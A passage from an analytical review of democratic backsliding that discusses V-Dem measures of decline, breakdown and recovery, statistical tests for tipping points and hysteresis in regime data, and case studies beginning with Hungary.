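| −0.38 | 0.63 | −1.15 |
| −0.40 | −1.16 | −1.16 |

The first 0.78 of the fall in support weakens the checks by only 0.53, but the last 0.02 weakens them by 1.79. When support (r) drops below about −0.385, the state of strong checks disappears, and the strength of the checks (x) falls from about 0.58 to −1.15 without any further loss of support. Strong checks return only when r exceeds about +0.385, so restoring support to −0.38, or even to 0, does not bring them back. If no feasible reform could raise support that far, the country would have passed a point of no return.

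The equation also makes precise Kasirzadeh's argument that erosion leaves a society vulnerable to modest shocks. When support is 0, a sudden blow must lower x by more than 1 to push the country into the weak state. At −0.2 a blow of about 0.67 is enough, and at −0.38 it takes only about 0.11. But as support falls from 0 to −0.38, the visible strength of the checks, x, falls only from 1.00 to 0.63, so an observer who tracked x alone would badly underestimate the loss of resilience.

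These results depend on the feedback. If the equation were r − x − x³, so that weakened checks tended to recover by themselves, x would rise and fall smoothly with support and follow the same path in both directions. To establish hysteresis, a researcher would therefore need evidence that weak checks weaken one another strongly enough to outweigh the forces that repair them, not just evidence that a democracy declined and then broke down.

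### Predictions that history can test

In several of these models, open attacks should meet more resistance than equal damage done in small, ambiguous steps. Fearon expects this because everyone can see an open attack. In the 2019 draft of their paper, Grillo and Prato similarly conclude from voters' emotions that elections deter serious, sudden blows to democratic norms but do not protect against gradual ones.

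Luo and Przeworski's model is an important exception, because its voters knowingly consent to a leader entrenching himself if they find him appealing enough. If people fail to resist because they misread a leader or can't tell what others think, monitors, a free press and clear legal limits should help. But better information will change little if people understand what he is doing and prefer him anyway.

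The models also disagree about which leaders are most dangerous. Luo and Przeworski find that the risk of backsliding is high under both very popular and very unpopular incumbents. A model by Hollyer, Klašnja and Titiunik (2023) links the risk to charisma, because a party is reluctant to discipline a leader who wins elections. The models give different answers on whether partisan division makes backsliding more likely. Even strong public support for democracy can backfire. In a model by Miller (2021), an opposition leader who knows that citizens will defend democracy is tempted to raise false alarms, and an incumbent who expects protests anyway has less reason to show restraint.

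The models differ most on recovery. If checks failed through a cascade of fear, they could return as abruptly as they collapsed once a few people resist and others follow. If a leader built up his advantage through laws and appointments, recovery should be slow and depend on someone undoing them. Under hysteresis, checks would return only when conditions were clearly better than just before the collapse, so even undoing the laws and appointments would not be enough.

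## What cross-national records show about speed, breakdown and recovery

The formal models differ most on recovery, and cross-national records can at least show how often it happens. Most of the recent counts rely on the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. More than 4,200 scholars and other experts rate countries' political institutions year by year, and V-Dem combines their ratings into indices from 0 to 1. Its Electoral Democracy Index covers the quality of elections and the freedoms of speech and association that elections depend on. Its Liberal Democracy Index also includes the strength of courts, legislatures and the rule of law.

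### How researchers identify a decline

Scores drift a little from year to year, so researchers need a rule for separating real decline from noise. In *Episodes of regime transformation*, Maerz, Edgell and colleagues set out the rule V-Dem now uses. An autocratization episode begins when a country's electoral score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. It ends once the score rises by 0.03 in one year, rises by 0.10 over five years, or goes five years without another fall of at least 0.01.

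Suppose Corvia, the invented country from earlier sections, scores 0.70 one year and then 0.69, 0.66, 0.66, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.63. The episode begins with the drop to 0.69, counts because the total loss of 0.11 is large enough, and ends with the rise to 0.63 after five years of decline. A coup that cut the score from 0.70 to 0.40 in a single year would also count as one episode, so the number of episodes doesn't show how fast democracies decline.

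The rule can miss very slow erosion. A country that lost 0.009 every year for twenty years would lose 0.18 in all without ever starting an episode, and one that lost 0.01 a year would qualify only in the tenth year. Something similar happened with Cambodia, which was already an autocracy. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) listed it as declining for the first time because small yearly losses over the previous decade had added up.

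A separate rule defines breakdown. To meet it, a country must first drop below V-Dem's line between democracy and autocracy, which depends mainly on whether the country holds free and fair multiparty elections. It must then abolish such elections, hold one that is not free and fair, or stay below the line for five years.

### How often decline ends in breakdown

Democracies seldom start a decline of this size. Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021), in *How democracies prevail*, examined 4,374 country-years between 1900 and 2019 in which a democracy was not already declining. An episode began in only 96 of them, or about 2 percent. After the Cold War, the yearly risk for any one democracy rose from 1.7 to 2.7 percent, an increase of about 60 percent. The number of new episodes rose more steeply, from 0.4 a year to about 2.3, because there were also many more democracies.

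Of the 84 episodes of democratic decline that had ended by 2019, only 19 (23 percent) ended without breakdown, and the share was almost the same before and after 1993. The overall share matches the lower of the two survival estimates that Nancy Bermeo compared. On average, these countries spent just under five years in decline while still counting as democracies.

The figures overstate the danger of the first steps of erosion. A democracy that loses 0.06 and then stops the decline does not appear in the data as an episode, and Boese and colleagues count it as having resisted decline altogether. Suppose 100 democracies begin to erode, 60 recover before losing 0.10, and 31 of the other 40 break down. The dataset would show a breakdown rate of 78 percent, although only 31 percent of the eroding democracies had broken down. The record shows that democracies rarely survive once they have lost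 a tenth of the scale, but not how often they stop the decline sooner.

The later paths of the declining democracies could be read as evidence of a tipping point. Maerz and colleagues found that 14 of the 19 survivors reversed their decline before reaching the line between democracy and autocracy. The other five, including Finland in the late 1930s and India in the 1970s, fell below it briefly and then recovered. None stabilized as a weaker democracy. Of the 65 countries that broke down, 51 continued to decline afterwards.

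A tipping point would produce this pattern, because a country near it would either recover or continue towards dictatorship. A determined leader who keeps eroding institutions until somebody removes him would also produce it, and the data do not record whether leaders had stopped. The lack of countries that settle between recovery and dictatorship may also be temporary. Nord and colleagues' 2026 report describes declines in Guyana and Mongolia that stalled at a lower level. V-Dem reclassified both countries as democracies after slight improvements in 2025, although it cannot confidently place either above the threshold for democracy.

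Boese and colleagues also found that democracies with strong courts and a long democratic past were less likely to start declining, and less likely to break down if they did. The result for courts fits the premise that damage accumulates, since a leader who has already weakened the judges faces less resistance to his next step. But it is a correlation across countries, and whatever makes a country's courts strong may also protect its democracy in other ways.

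### How often democracy returns

A U-turn is an autocratization episode that is followed within about five years by renewed democratization. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) found 98 U-turns in 65 countries between 1900 and 2022. U-turns made up 48 percent of all autocratization episodes and 70 percent of those in the last 30 years. On average, the turn came about five years after the decline started.

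This seems to contradict the finding that more than three-quarters of declining democracies break down. The two fit together because a democracy can break down and return soon afterwards. Of the 44 U-turns that began in democracies, 39 included a breakdown, and almost all of those countries became democracies again. In a policy brief from 2025, V-Dem combined both counts for 1900 to 2023:

| What happened to declines that began in democracies | Share |
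|---|---|
| The country stopped the decline before breakdown | 11 percent |
| Democracy broke down, then returned in a U-turn | 46 percent |
| Democracy broke down and did not return in a U-turn (the remainder) | 43 percent |

The 11 percent survival rate in the table is about half the 23 percent that Boese and colleagues found, and the brief does not explain the difference. The lower rate is based on nine surviving democracies and the higher one on 19. V-Dem revises its scores for past years with every edition, and with so few survivors, reclassifying ten of them halves the rate. Both counts support the claim that most declines of this size end in breakdown, but neither supports a precise figure.

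In Nord and colleagues' data, 93 percent of U-turns returned the country to its earlier level of democracy or above it. But 54 of the 98 U-turns began in countries that were already autocracies, so in most cases a full recovery meant regaining a modest amount of freedom. The 93 percent also leaves out countries that made no U-turn. With those included, about 45 percent of all declines ended with the earlier level restored.

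Some recoveries do not last. Ecuador, which recovered soon after Rafael Correa left office, is again close to joining V-Dem's list of declining countries, as President Daniel Noboa responds to organised crime with harsh measures. The Maldives has also begun to decline. Zambia became an autocracy in 2013 and a democracy again in 2022, after voters had removed President Edgar Lungu. By 2025 it had fallen just below the threshold for democracy under his successor.

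Even so, this record is strong evidence against the premise that recovery after breakdown is unlikely. It is weaker evidence about hysteresis, because a restored score does not show what it took to restore it. To find out, researchers would need to compare the economy, public opinion and outside pressure at the same level of democracy during decline and during recovery.

V-Dem's brief reports that no democracy had regained its previous level after breaking down in a decline that lasted more than ten years, with the possible exception of Bolivia. This finding does resemble a point of no return. V-Dem concludes that opponents need to act within roughly one electoral cycle.

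That advice may be sound, but the pattern could arise even if a longer decline does not itself make recovery harder. Countries with strong oppositions tend to end their declines early, so declines that last ten years are mostly in countries where the opposition was weak from the start. Suppose half of democracies have oppositions that can defeat an aspiring autocrat at the first election, and the other half have oppositions that never can. After ten years only the second group would still be declining, and none of them would recover, but their chances would have been just as poor in the first year. Loyalist appointments and captured broadcasters probably do make later recovery harder, but the duration figures alone are not enough to tell by how much.

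### Coups, takeovers and the protection of wealth

Combining all democratic breakdowns can hide the difference between overthrow by outsiders, usually soldiers, and takeover by elected leaders. Maeda (2010), in *Two Modes of Democratic Breakdown*, separated the two and found that they have different causes. Svolik (2015), in *Which Democracies Will Last?*, found that new democracies that survive long enough become much safer from coups, but found no comparable fall in the risk that an incumbent takes over.

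A democracy's age therefore protects it least against the slower form of breakdown. This may be because an elected leader already controls part of the state and can use lawful powers to take the rest, whereas a coup requires soldiers to openly break rules they have followed for decades.

The two risks can also occur in sequence. Maerz and colleagues compared their episodes since 1946 with records of coups and found that coups typically came towards the end of a decline. More than a third of the episodes that ended in breakdown included at least one coup, while none of the episodes that democracy survived included a successful coup. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis predicts the same order.

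An economic crisis or an insurgency could instead cause both the decline and the coup. Experts who know that a coup followed may also rate the preceding years more harshly than they would have at the time.

The apparent strength of Mali's institutions was a poor guide to how large a shock they could survive. The country had held democratic elections for twenty years, and observers called it a model for Africa. It was preparing for what would have been its third peaceful transfer of power when soldiers took over in March 2012. Boese and colleagues point to problems that the elections had concealed, including corruption, weak parties, an overly powerful presidency and a growing rebellion in the north.

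Some scholars think the alarm about established democracies is overdone. In *How Great Is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, Treisman (2023) noted that the share of countries with liberal democracy had fallen from 24 to 19 percent since 2010, but the share with democracy of any kind was still near its all-time high. He estimated that the risk of breakdown in a democracy as rich and long-lived as the United States was extremely low. Brownlee and Miao (2022) argue in *Why Democracies Survive* that rich democracies will almost always endure, even when leaders try to undermine them.

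The record supports the view that wealth and age help protect democracies from breakdown. In 2025, Western Europe and North America was still the only region where V-Dem classed every country as a democracy. But Greece, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States were all becoming less democratic, so wealth and age do not prevent substantial erosion.

Boese and colleagues found that richer democracies were less likely to start declining, but did not find that wealth helped a democracy avoid breakdown once decline had begun. If that is right, rich democracies have survived mainly because they rarely started to decline, and their record is little evidence of what would happen if several of them did. But the second result is weak, because so few of the 84 completed episodes were in rich countries that a real protective effect would be hard to detect.

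### The world in 2025

In their 2026 report, Nord and colleagues counted 44 countries in an autocratization episode at the end of 2025, down from a record 50 in 2021, and only 18 democratizing. The fall is only partly good news, because some episodes end when a leader has finished building a stable autocracy, as in Russia and Turkey. Of the 44 countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those democracies (54 percent) have since broken down. That share will probably rise, because eight of the 13 remaining democracies joined the list only in the last two years.

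The report also shows how much the speed of decline varies. The table covers eight of the ten countries with the largest losses among those that had been fairly stable beforehand. It omits the United States and Kuwait, which was never a democracy in this period.

| Country | Last year before decline | Change in Liberal Democracy Index by 2025 | Average loss per year | Status in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
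| Hungary | 2009 | −0.451 | 0.028 | Autocracy since 2018 |
| Serbia | 2009 | −0.313 | 0.020 | Autocracy since 2014 |
| India | 2008 | −0.309 | 0.018 | Autocracy since 2017 |
| Mexico | 2019 | −0.207 | 0.035 | Autocracy since 2024 |
| Peru | 2020 | −0.200 | 0.040 | Democracy |
| Greece | 2019 | −0.195 | 0.033 | Democracy |
| Slovakia | 2022 | −0.187 | 0.062 | Democracy |
| Argentina | 2023 | −0.171 | 0.086 | Democracy |

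The three slowest declines all ended in autocracy, while the two fastest, in Slovakia and Argentina, have not. This doesn't mean that slow decline is more dangerous, because those two declines have lasted only two or three years so far, and the four countries that broke down took five to nine years to do so.

Falls much larger than these in a single year are very rare. Since 2000, V-Dem has recorded only six that were larger than the fall in the United States in 2025. Five followed military coups, in Burkina Faso, Fiji, Myanmar and twice in Thailand, and the sixth followed the self-coup in Tunisia. Data going back to 1789 include 35 such falls, about one in every 700 yearly scores.

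Each of the six recent falls came with a very large act, such as Corvia's president filling 50 posts at once, so none of them is evidence of a threshold. El Salvador is a more interesting case because its score fell between 2019 and 2021 at a rate otherwise seen almost only after coups, under an elected president with a loyal legislature. But the judges of its highest court were replaced, which is not a small act either.

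Media censorship was the most common form of decline, worsening in 32 of the 44 countries where democracy was eroding. Repression of civil society organisations had worsened in 30, up from 22 of 45 a year earlier, and election commissions had lost independence in 25. The legislature's power to investigate the government had declined markedly in 20 countries, and its power to oversee the government in 19.

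V-Dem's 2025 brief also states that leaders typically attack the media and civil society first. This is hard to reconcile with Sato and colleagues' finding that courts and legislatures tended to weaken first. The 2026 figures show how many countries have declined on each indicator so far, but not which indicator declined first, so they cannot resolve the disagreement. If a country's parliament weakened slightly in the first year and the government crushed the press in the fifth, these figures would show only the attack on the press.

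Ten countries were making U-turns in 2025. Brazil, Botswana, Guatemala, Lesotho and Poland had reversed their decline before democracy broke down. Bolivia, Mauritius and Zambia had restored democracy after it broke down, though Zambia has since slipped back. Benin has improved a little but remains an autocracy, and Thailand was an autocracy throughout.

Mauritius made the largest gain. Its government had censored the media and tapped telephones, and V-Dem classed the country as an autocracy from 2023, but voters still removed the government in 2024. Zambian voters had done the same in 2021, although V-Dem had classed Zambia as an autocracy since 2013. Elections can therefore still remove a government in some countries where the dataset records a breakdown, which is one reason so many breakdowns are brief.

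### Whether the scores measure what happened

All these findings depend on expert judgement, and experts can make the same mistakes. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) used indicators that require little judgement, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. The two kinds of measure might differ because experts had become more pessimistic, perhaps due to widespread news about backsliding, or because leaders had switched to subtler methods that objective indicators miss. Little and Meng could not rule out the second explanation, but argued that the existing evidence did not establish it.

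Knutsen and colleagues (2024), who include researchers from V-Dem, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They argued that the supposedly objective indicators also depend on choices about what to count, and that they cover only part of what democracy means. They tested V-Dem's ratings for signs of growing pessimism and found little evidence of it.

The reply is strongest on elections. A popular leader can win honestly while he weakens the courts and the press, and a count of defeated incumbents will not show the damage. This makes it difficult to test the accumulative hypothesis, which is about quiet, lawful erosion. We depend most on expert opinion to measure that kind of erosion, whereas coups and cancelled elections are much easier to verify.

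The size of the global decline also depends on how researchers average countries. If every country counts equally, the Liberal Democracy Index has fallen by 10 percent since its 2012 peak and is back at its 1995 level. Weighted by population, it has fallen by 30 percent since 2003 and is back at its 1978 level, largely because of India. The first figure is more useful for studying how often democracies decline, and the second for studying how many people have lost rights.

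Averaging can also make sudden change look gradual. Suppose Corvia's government takes over the supreme court in a single day in 2020. Five experts each lower their rating of the court's independence from 4 to 1, but in different years. One expects the court to lose its independence and lowers her rating in 2019, and the others follow one per year from 2020 to 2023. The average falls from 4 to 3.4, then 2.8, 2.2, 1.6 and finally 1, which looks like five years of steady erosion. V-Dem uses a more elaborate statistical model than a plain average, but any method that combines early and late judgements will tend to blur the date of a sudden change.

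The same thing happens when researchers combine institutions or countries. If five countries each lose 0.30 in a single year, one country per year, their average falls by a steady 0.06 a year. A gradual decline in the world average is therefore compatible with a series of sudden national collapses.

Categories have the opposite effect and can make gradual change look sudden. V-Dem counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies in 2025, but 21 countries were so close to the line between the two that measurement error could have put them on either side, so there may have been as few as 74 democracies or as many as 95. Mexico, one of the 21, has a fifth of the population of Latin America and the Caribbean, so a slight change in its score can move that fifth from democracy to autocracy in a single year. Nothing in the way V-Dem draws the line shows that decline speeds up there, although Nord and colleagues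 note that some assessments treat it as a critical "tipping point".

Other datasets identify different breakdowns. Maerz and colleagues compared their 65 breakdowns with three older lists. Boix, Miller and Rosato's list recorded a breakdown during 26 of the same episodes, the Polity index during 30, and Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland's list during only 11, partly because it covers a shorter period. Researchers who disagree about whether or when a democracy broke down will also disagree about how much erosion came first.

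A rise of 0.03 in one year is enough to end an episode, so a long decline interrupted by one good year can enter the data as two short ones. Anyone who looks for tipping points in these scores, including researchers who borrow methods from physics, has to check that an apparent jump or pause comes from the country's politics and not from how V-Dem compiled the score.

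## Statistical tests for tipping points in the history of regimes

If democracies have tipping points, past declines should show traces of them. Researchers have looked for sudden jumps between long periods of calm, levels of democracy at which countries rarely stay, and signs of weakness shortly before a collapse. Physicists have done much of this work, using methods first developed to study ecosystems and moving particles.

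### Long calm and rare large jumps

Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes*, reduced V-Dem's yearly ratings for 1900 to 2021 to two composite scores and treated each country as a point that moves as its scores change. The first score measures how democratic a country is, and the second reflects a trade-off between orderly elections and civil liberties. Wiesner, Bien and Wilson (2024), in *The principal components of electoral regimes*, had found that these two scores capture about 80 percent of the variation in 24 ratings.

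A country's step is the distance it moves in a year. Most steps are tiny, but large ones are far more common than they would be under a bell curve. Uhlig and colleagues described the large steps with a power law, in which frequency falls as size rises, at a rate set by an exponent. They estimated the exponent to be between 1.6 and 2.4. With an exponent of 2, steps above a given size are ten times as common as steps above ten times that size.

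If the exponent is 2 or below, the theoretical average step is infinite. The measured average keeps growing as more years of data are added, because eventually a new record jump outweighs the earlier ones. Real scores have a maximum and a minimum, so the true average step is finite, but an average from a few decades of data can still be badly wrong. The word "critical" in the paper's title refers to this mathematical boundary and does not mean that countries are close to collapse.

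Waiting times, the periods in which a country stays in roughly the same position, also followed a power law, with an exponent near 1. With that exponent, half of all waits last more than two years, 10% last more than ten years, and 2% last more than 50 years. Results from the older Polity index look similar. In *The Cultural Evolution of Democracy*, the average time between institutional changes was 9.3 years but the median was only 4.6, because a few long waits pulled up the average.

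The evidence for jumps is stronger than the evidence for a power law. If large steps followed a power law, the estimated exponent would stay about the same whatever minimum size counted as large. Uhlig and colleagues tried minimums from 0.03 to 0.25 units, and the exponent kept changing. They think the limits of the V-Dem scale cut the tail short, perhaps exponentially. They report no test of other heavy-tailed distributions, such as the lognormal, which can look much like a power law over a limited range.

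The range of exponents is also wide. At an exponent of 1.6, about 25 percent of the large steps would be at least ten times the minimum size, compared with 4 percent at 2.4. The minimum mainly used, 0.1, is less than 1 percent of the largest step on the democracy score, so the "large" steps include many modest changes as well as revolutions.

### Whether damage builds up before a jump

Uhlig and colleagues then simulated a process called a continuous-time random walk, in which a country waits for a random number of years, jumps a random distance and waits again. They ran 10,000 simulated histories of 31 years each and compared them with 108 countries from 1990 to 2020. The simulated countries moved about as far on average as the real ones and differed from one another about as much.

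No damage builds up in this simulation. The size of each jump is independent of all earlier jumps, and the chance of one depends only on how long ago the country last moved. Suppose Corvia's last ten moves were all small losses of judicial independence, while its neighbour's were all small gains. If both countries last moved in the same year, they have the same chance of a large jump the next year in the simulation. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis implies that Corvia is in much greater danger. Since a model without accumulation reproduces the record this well, a long calm followed by a jump is not evidence that damage accumulated during the calm.

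The result is not evidence against accumulation either, because the comparison covers only how far countries move, and a process with hidden damage could produce the same distances. It would be better to test whether jumps are larger after longer waits, or more likely after a run of small losses, but Uhlig and colleagues do not report such a test.

The waiting times before jumps are slight evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis. If damage builds up unseen during quiet years, the risk of a jump should rise the longer a country has been quiet. Under the estimated rule, the risk falls from about 9 percent a year after ten quiet years to about 2 percent after 50. But sturdy countries make up most of the long waits, so the overall risk could fall even if it were rising within each fragile country.

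The large steps also have very different causes. Uhlig and colleagues' examples include Japan's transition after the Second World War, Spain's move to democracy, Hitler's consolidation of power in 1933, Chile's coup of 1973 and the revolutions in Cuba and Iran. They kept these events in the data and do not report the tail without coups, wars and revolutions. Many of the largest steps probably came from very large shocks, so they are not evidence of a threshold. To learn whether small steps by elected leaders can have outsized effects, researchers would need to exclude such events, look only at declines that began in democracies, and see whether a heavy tail remained. Even then, the data may spread one jump over several years because experts date the same event differently.

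### Stable regions and the space between them

A tipping point usually separates two stable conditions, so researchers have also mapped where countries tend to stay. Uhlig and colleagues measured how long each country took to move 0.1 units from its starting position. Only the democratic region remained stable in all four 30-year periods since 1900. Early in the twentieth century, a group of colonies and monarchies formed a second stable region, which had disappeared by mid-century. A stable autocratic region replaced it and has weakened since 1990. These averages exclude countries that never moved 0.1 units, so they understate how stable the most stable regimes were.

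*Unraveling 20th-century political regime dynamics using the physics of diffusion* (Pirker-Díaz, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) examines how fast countries move away from similar starting points. In ordinary diffusion, such as ink spreading in still water, particles typically travel twice as far in four years as in one. They travel less far if something traps them and farther if something carries them along. The study used 25 V-Dem ratings to group similar countries, then measured their movement over the next one to three years.

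| Type of regime | Example | How it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Electoral autocracy | Albania, 1945–1991 | Stable for long periods, then changes rapidly and dramatically |
| Narrow unstable zone | Rwanda, 1978–1989 | Shifts quickly, in smaller steps |
| Broad middle | Argentina, 1904–1983 | Close to a random walk |
| Full democracy | Norway, 1946–2021 | Changes little, and usually gradually |

In this analysis, long calm followed by sudden collapse is more typical of autocracies than of democracies. The published version, *Scaling laws of political regime dynamics* (2025), also finds that destabilizing autocracies move fastest. The narrow unstable zone is near the autocratic end of the map, so it does not mark a level at which an eroding democracy suddenly becomes fragile.

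Poland moved from slow to ordinary diffusion between 2015 and 2019, which fits the idea that erosion makes a democracy's position less stable. Poland later reversed its decline, so the loss of stability did not make the decline irreversible. Pirker-Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that they treat countries as independent of one another. The fall of the Soviet bloc changed many countries at once, so the data contain fewer independent cases of rapid change than they seem to.

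Regimes in the middle of the scale can be unstable without there being a tipping point. In *Quantifying the ‘end of history’ through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach*, another analysis of Polity scores, regimes in the exact middle had about a 78 percent chance of keeping their score from one observation to the next, while the chance for full democracies and full autocracies was close to 100 percent. The main pattern also appears in a simple model in which a country that changes score is equally likely to move to any other score. Countries in the middle change more often in this model, but nothing pushes them towards either extreme.

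*Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* (Bae, Shimao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of two stable conditions. It uses data on 148 countries and territories from 1992 to 2022 to estimate the average direction of change, and the random variation around it, at each combination of democracy, inequality and income. Rich countries moved, on average, towards either high or low democracy. Between the two, the average movement was weak and random changes were large. Poorer countries tended to move towards moderate democracy with fairly high inequality.

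The pattern for rich countries resembles the two stable states in the equation with hysteresis. But Bae and colleagues inferred it by pooling different countries, and the low-democracy state probably depends on a few rich autocracies, such as the Gulf monarchies. Those countries did not become autocracies through democratic erosion, so they are not evidence that a rich democracy would settle in the same state. The model's results also depend heavily on chance. When Bae and colleagues simulated the United States 1,000 times from its position in 1992, the results for 2022 covered a wide range of levels of democracy and inequality.

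Wiesner and colleagues report a different kind of threshold. Among countries less democratic than the average for the whole period, orderly elections often go with few civil liberties, as in Cuba and Vietnam. Above that level, election quality and civil liberties rise together. They interpret this as a change in feedback, where the two can suppress each other below the threshold but reinforce each other above it. They also suggest that well-run elections help stabilise both democracies and autocracies.

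This pattern across countries does not show that a country crossing the line would start to decline faster, but it is a reason to pay particular attention to elections. Between 2011 and 2021, Hungary, Poland and the United States lost more in election quality than in civil liberties. Wiesner and colleagues leave open whether that loss made them less stable.

*Function-Valued Causal Influence in Nonlinear Time Series* (2026) comes closer to searching for thresholds directly. It examines 50 statistical links between democratic institutions and classifies five as having a threshold, meaning that one institution affects another only past a certain level. In 16 links, the effect levels off. The paper also labels 49 links as reversing direction between less and more democratic countries, but labels 43 as always running in the same direction. At least 42 links must therefore have both labels, so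 the labels warrant caution. Taken at face value, the results suggest that thresholds between institutions exist but are uncommon.

### Slower recovery as a warning sign

Near some tipping points, a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances, which researchers call critical slowing down. A marble in a steep bowl rolls back quickly after a nudge, and as the bowl gets shallower it rolls back more slowly, until a nudge sends it over the edge. In the equation with hysteresis, a small disturbance takes about ten times as long to fade when support is at −0.38, just before the collapse, as when it is at 0.

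Suppose small scandals keep pushing Corvia's blocking rate, the share of unlawful acts its institutions stop, a point or two below 90 percent. In a healthy Corvia, half the gap closes each month, but near the tipping point only a tenth does. The correlation between one month's rate and the next therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.9. New scandals also arrive before the effects of old ones have faded, so the typical swing doubles even though the scandals are no worse. Researchers therefore look for rising autocorrelation (the correlation of a series with its own recent past) and rising variance.

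Yearly data would hide most of this. The correlation between one January and the next would be almost zero in the healthy Corvia and only about 0.28 near the tipping point. With 30 yearly scores, chance alone often produces correlations of 0.2 or more, so nobody could reliably tell the two apart. Detecting a rise is even harder, because researchers have to compare an earlier period with a later one, and each has fewer scores. Democracies that broke down had typically been declining for about five years, which gives researchers about five yearly scores. Many V-Dem ratings also barely change from year to year, so researchers cannot use them to measure how small disturbances fade.

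Even with better data, these tests could give the wrong answer. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews cases in which systems shifted suddenly without slowing down first, and others in which they slowed down without a sudden shift. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus, Gelbaum and Watson, 2019) describes systems that show the opposite signs. In its example, the system recovers faster from disturbances and fluctuates less, but it has less far to move before it shifts to another state. If variance can either rise or fall before a shift, researchers need to know which kind of system they have before they can interpret a change in variance.

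Statistical tests for tipping points have a mixed record even in ecology, where data are often better. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025) report in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* that common warning signs did poorly at predicting when forests would die off. They also note that studies mostly report systems that shifted and include few that stayed stable. Without stable cases, researchers can't tell how often a warning sign is a false alarm. A useful test for democracies would need frequent records, such as monthly figures on whether governments obey court rulings, from countries where democracy recovered as well as those where it broke down.

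These problems weaken Kasirzadeh's suggestion that continuous monitoring could help locate critical thresholds. Monitoring can still usefully show that courts or elections are getting worse. But the absence of critical slowing down would not mean that a democracy was safe, and a coup could overthrow it without this warning sign.

### Tipping points in public opinion

Opinion polls are frequent enough for this method. *Critical Transitions in Public Opinion* (Chung, Chew and Lai, 2016) used state results from US presidential elections between 1980 and 2008, together with presidential approval ratings. It reported slowing down in the ratings in 1991, a year before George H. W. Bush lost the presidency, and hysteresis in California and 17 other swing states. California voted Republican in the 1980s and turned sharply away from the party in 1992. By 2000 the Republicans had regained their popularity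 in Texas, but not in California.

The votes and ratings are real data, but the explanation comes from a simulation. Simulated voters either follow the majority around them or choose according to how attractive each party is, and some never change their minds. When enough voters follow the majority, a party that loses its lead can win it back only by becoming more attractive than it was before the loss. Chung and colleagues fitted the model to each state separately, with only eight elections per state.

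The estimate of the Republicans' attractiveness comes from their average vote in 13 states that always supported them. This assumes that a candidate who appealed to Texas appealed equally to California. If California's population changed, or if the party adopted positions that Texans liked and Californians did not, the same pattern would appear without hysteresis. The 1991 signal also has a simpler explanation, which is that Bush's approval was falling from its peak after the Gulf War, and a steady fall produces high autocorrelation unless researchers first remove the trend.

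The model predicted 219 Republican electoral votes in 2012, close to the actual 206. For 2016, Chung and colleagues said that the Republicans could lose with 175 to 228 electoral votes if Barack Obama's approval stayed at about 52 percent, but Donald Trump won. Even if they are right about 1991, the tipping point was in support for a party. Voters replaced a president in a normal election, which democratic checks are supposed to allow.

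The evidence that division gives early warning of political change is weaker still. *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics* (Jochim and Bornholdt, 2026) simulates people who copy their neighbours' opinions. Popular opinions spread more easily, and new ones appear from time to time. The population splits into more and more groups well before the opinion that eventually takes over becomes widespread, so fragmentation works as a warning sign within the simulation. The takeover is permanent only because the model's rules prevent people from returning to an opinion they have held before.

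Jochim and Bornholdt's historical data cover internal wars in China, deadly riots in the United States and disturbances in Europe. Violent events clustered strongly in time in China and the United States, and weakly or not at all in Europe. In the Chinese and American data, violence rose at an accelerating rate before its peaks, as opinion changes do in the model. But the data contain no measure of fragmentation, so they cannot show whether fragmentation preceded the violence or any change of government.

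## Slow takeovers: Hungary, Venezuela, Turkey and Poland

Yearly scores can show that a democracy declined, but case histories are better suited to showing whether one step made the next easier. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2021) compares sixteen cases from Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa and the United States and identifies three mechanisms. Polarization weakens support for the political centre and helps an autocratic candidate win office. Control of the legislature then lets him rewrite the laws on courts, the press and elections. Finally, he moves in small steps, which divide and disorient his opponents.

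In *Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman add that control of the legislature seems necessary. They also argue that legally ambiguous steps often keep the public from seeing what is happening until it is too late to respond. Each step gives the executive new powers and leaves the opposition less organized, which is the kind of accumulation Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires. But every country in the comparison backslid, so the comparison cannot show how often polarized countries with dominant parties avoid backsliding.

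Opponents' actions may also affect the outcome. Cleary and Öztürk (2022), in *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?*, distinguish moderate opposition, which tries to block particular measures until the next election, from radical opposition, which tries to force the leader out before then. In the five countries they studied, opponents were mostly moderate during the leader's first term, but their strategies diverged after he was re-elected.

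| Leader | Opposition after his second election victory | How his rule ended, or what it became |
|---|---|---|
| Hugo Chávez, Venezuela | Radical, 2002–2007 | Authoritarian takeover |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | Radical, 2008–2010 and 2015–2016 | Authoritarian takeover |
| Thaksin Shinawatra, Thailand | Radical, 2006 | Military coup |
| Evo Morales, Bolivia | Moderate until 2019 | Military-backed upheaval |
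| Rafael Correa, Ecuador | Moderate | Normal election of a successor |

Cleary and Öztürk argue that failed attempts to oust a leader cost the opposition public support and give him a pretext for taking more power. They also expect a leader's power to grow with each successful encroachment, which makes waiting harder to justify after a second defeat. These two explanations are difficult to separate because opponents in Venezuela and Turkey may have turned radical in response to leaders who were more dangerous to begin with, and five countries are too few to tell.

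### Hungary's two-thirds majority

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its Christian Democratic ally won 53 percent of the list vote and 68 percent of the seats in Hungary's single-chamber parliament. Two-thirds of the members can amend the constitution, so observers could have identified a legal threshold that night. One seat short of it, Orbán could still have passed ordinary laws, but he could not have changed the rules that limited them.

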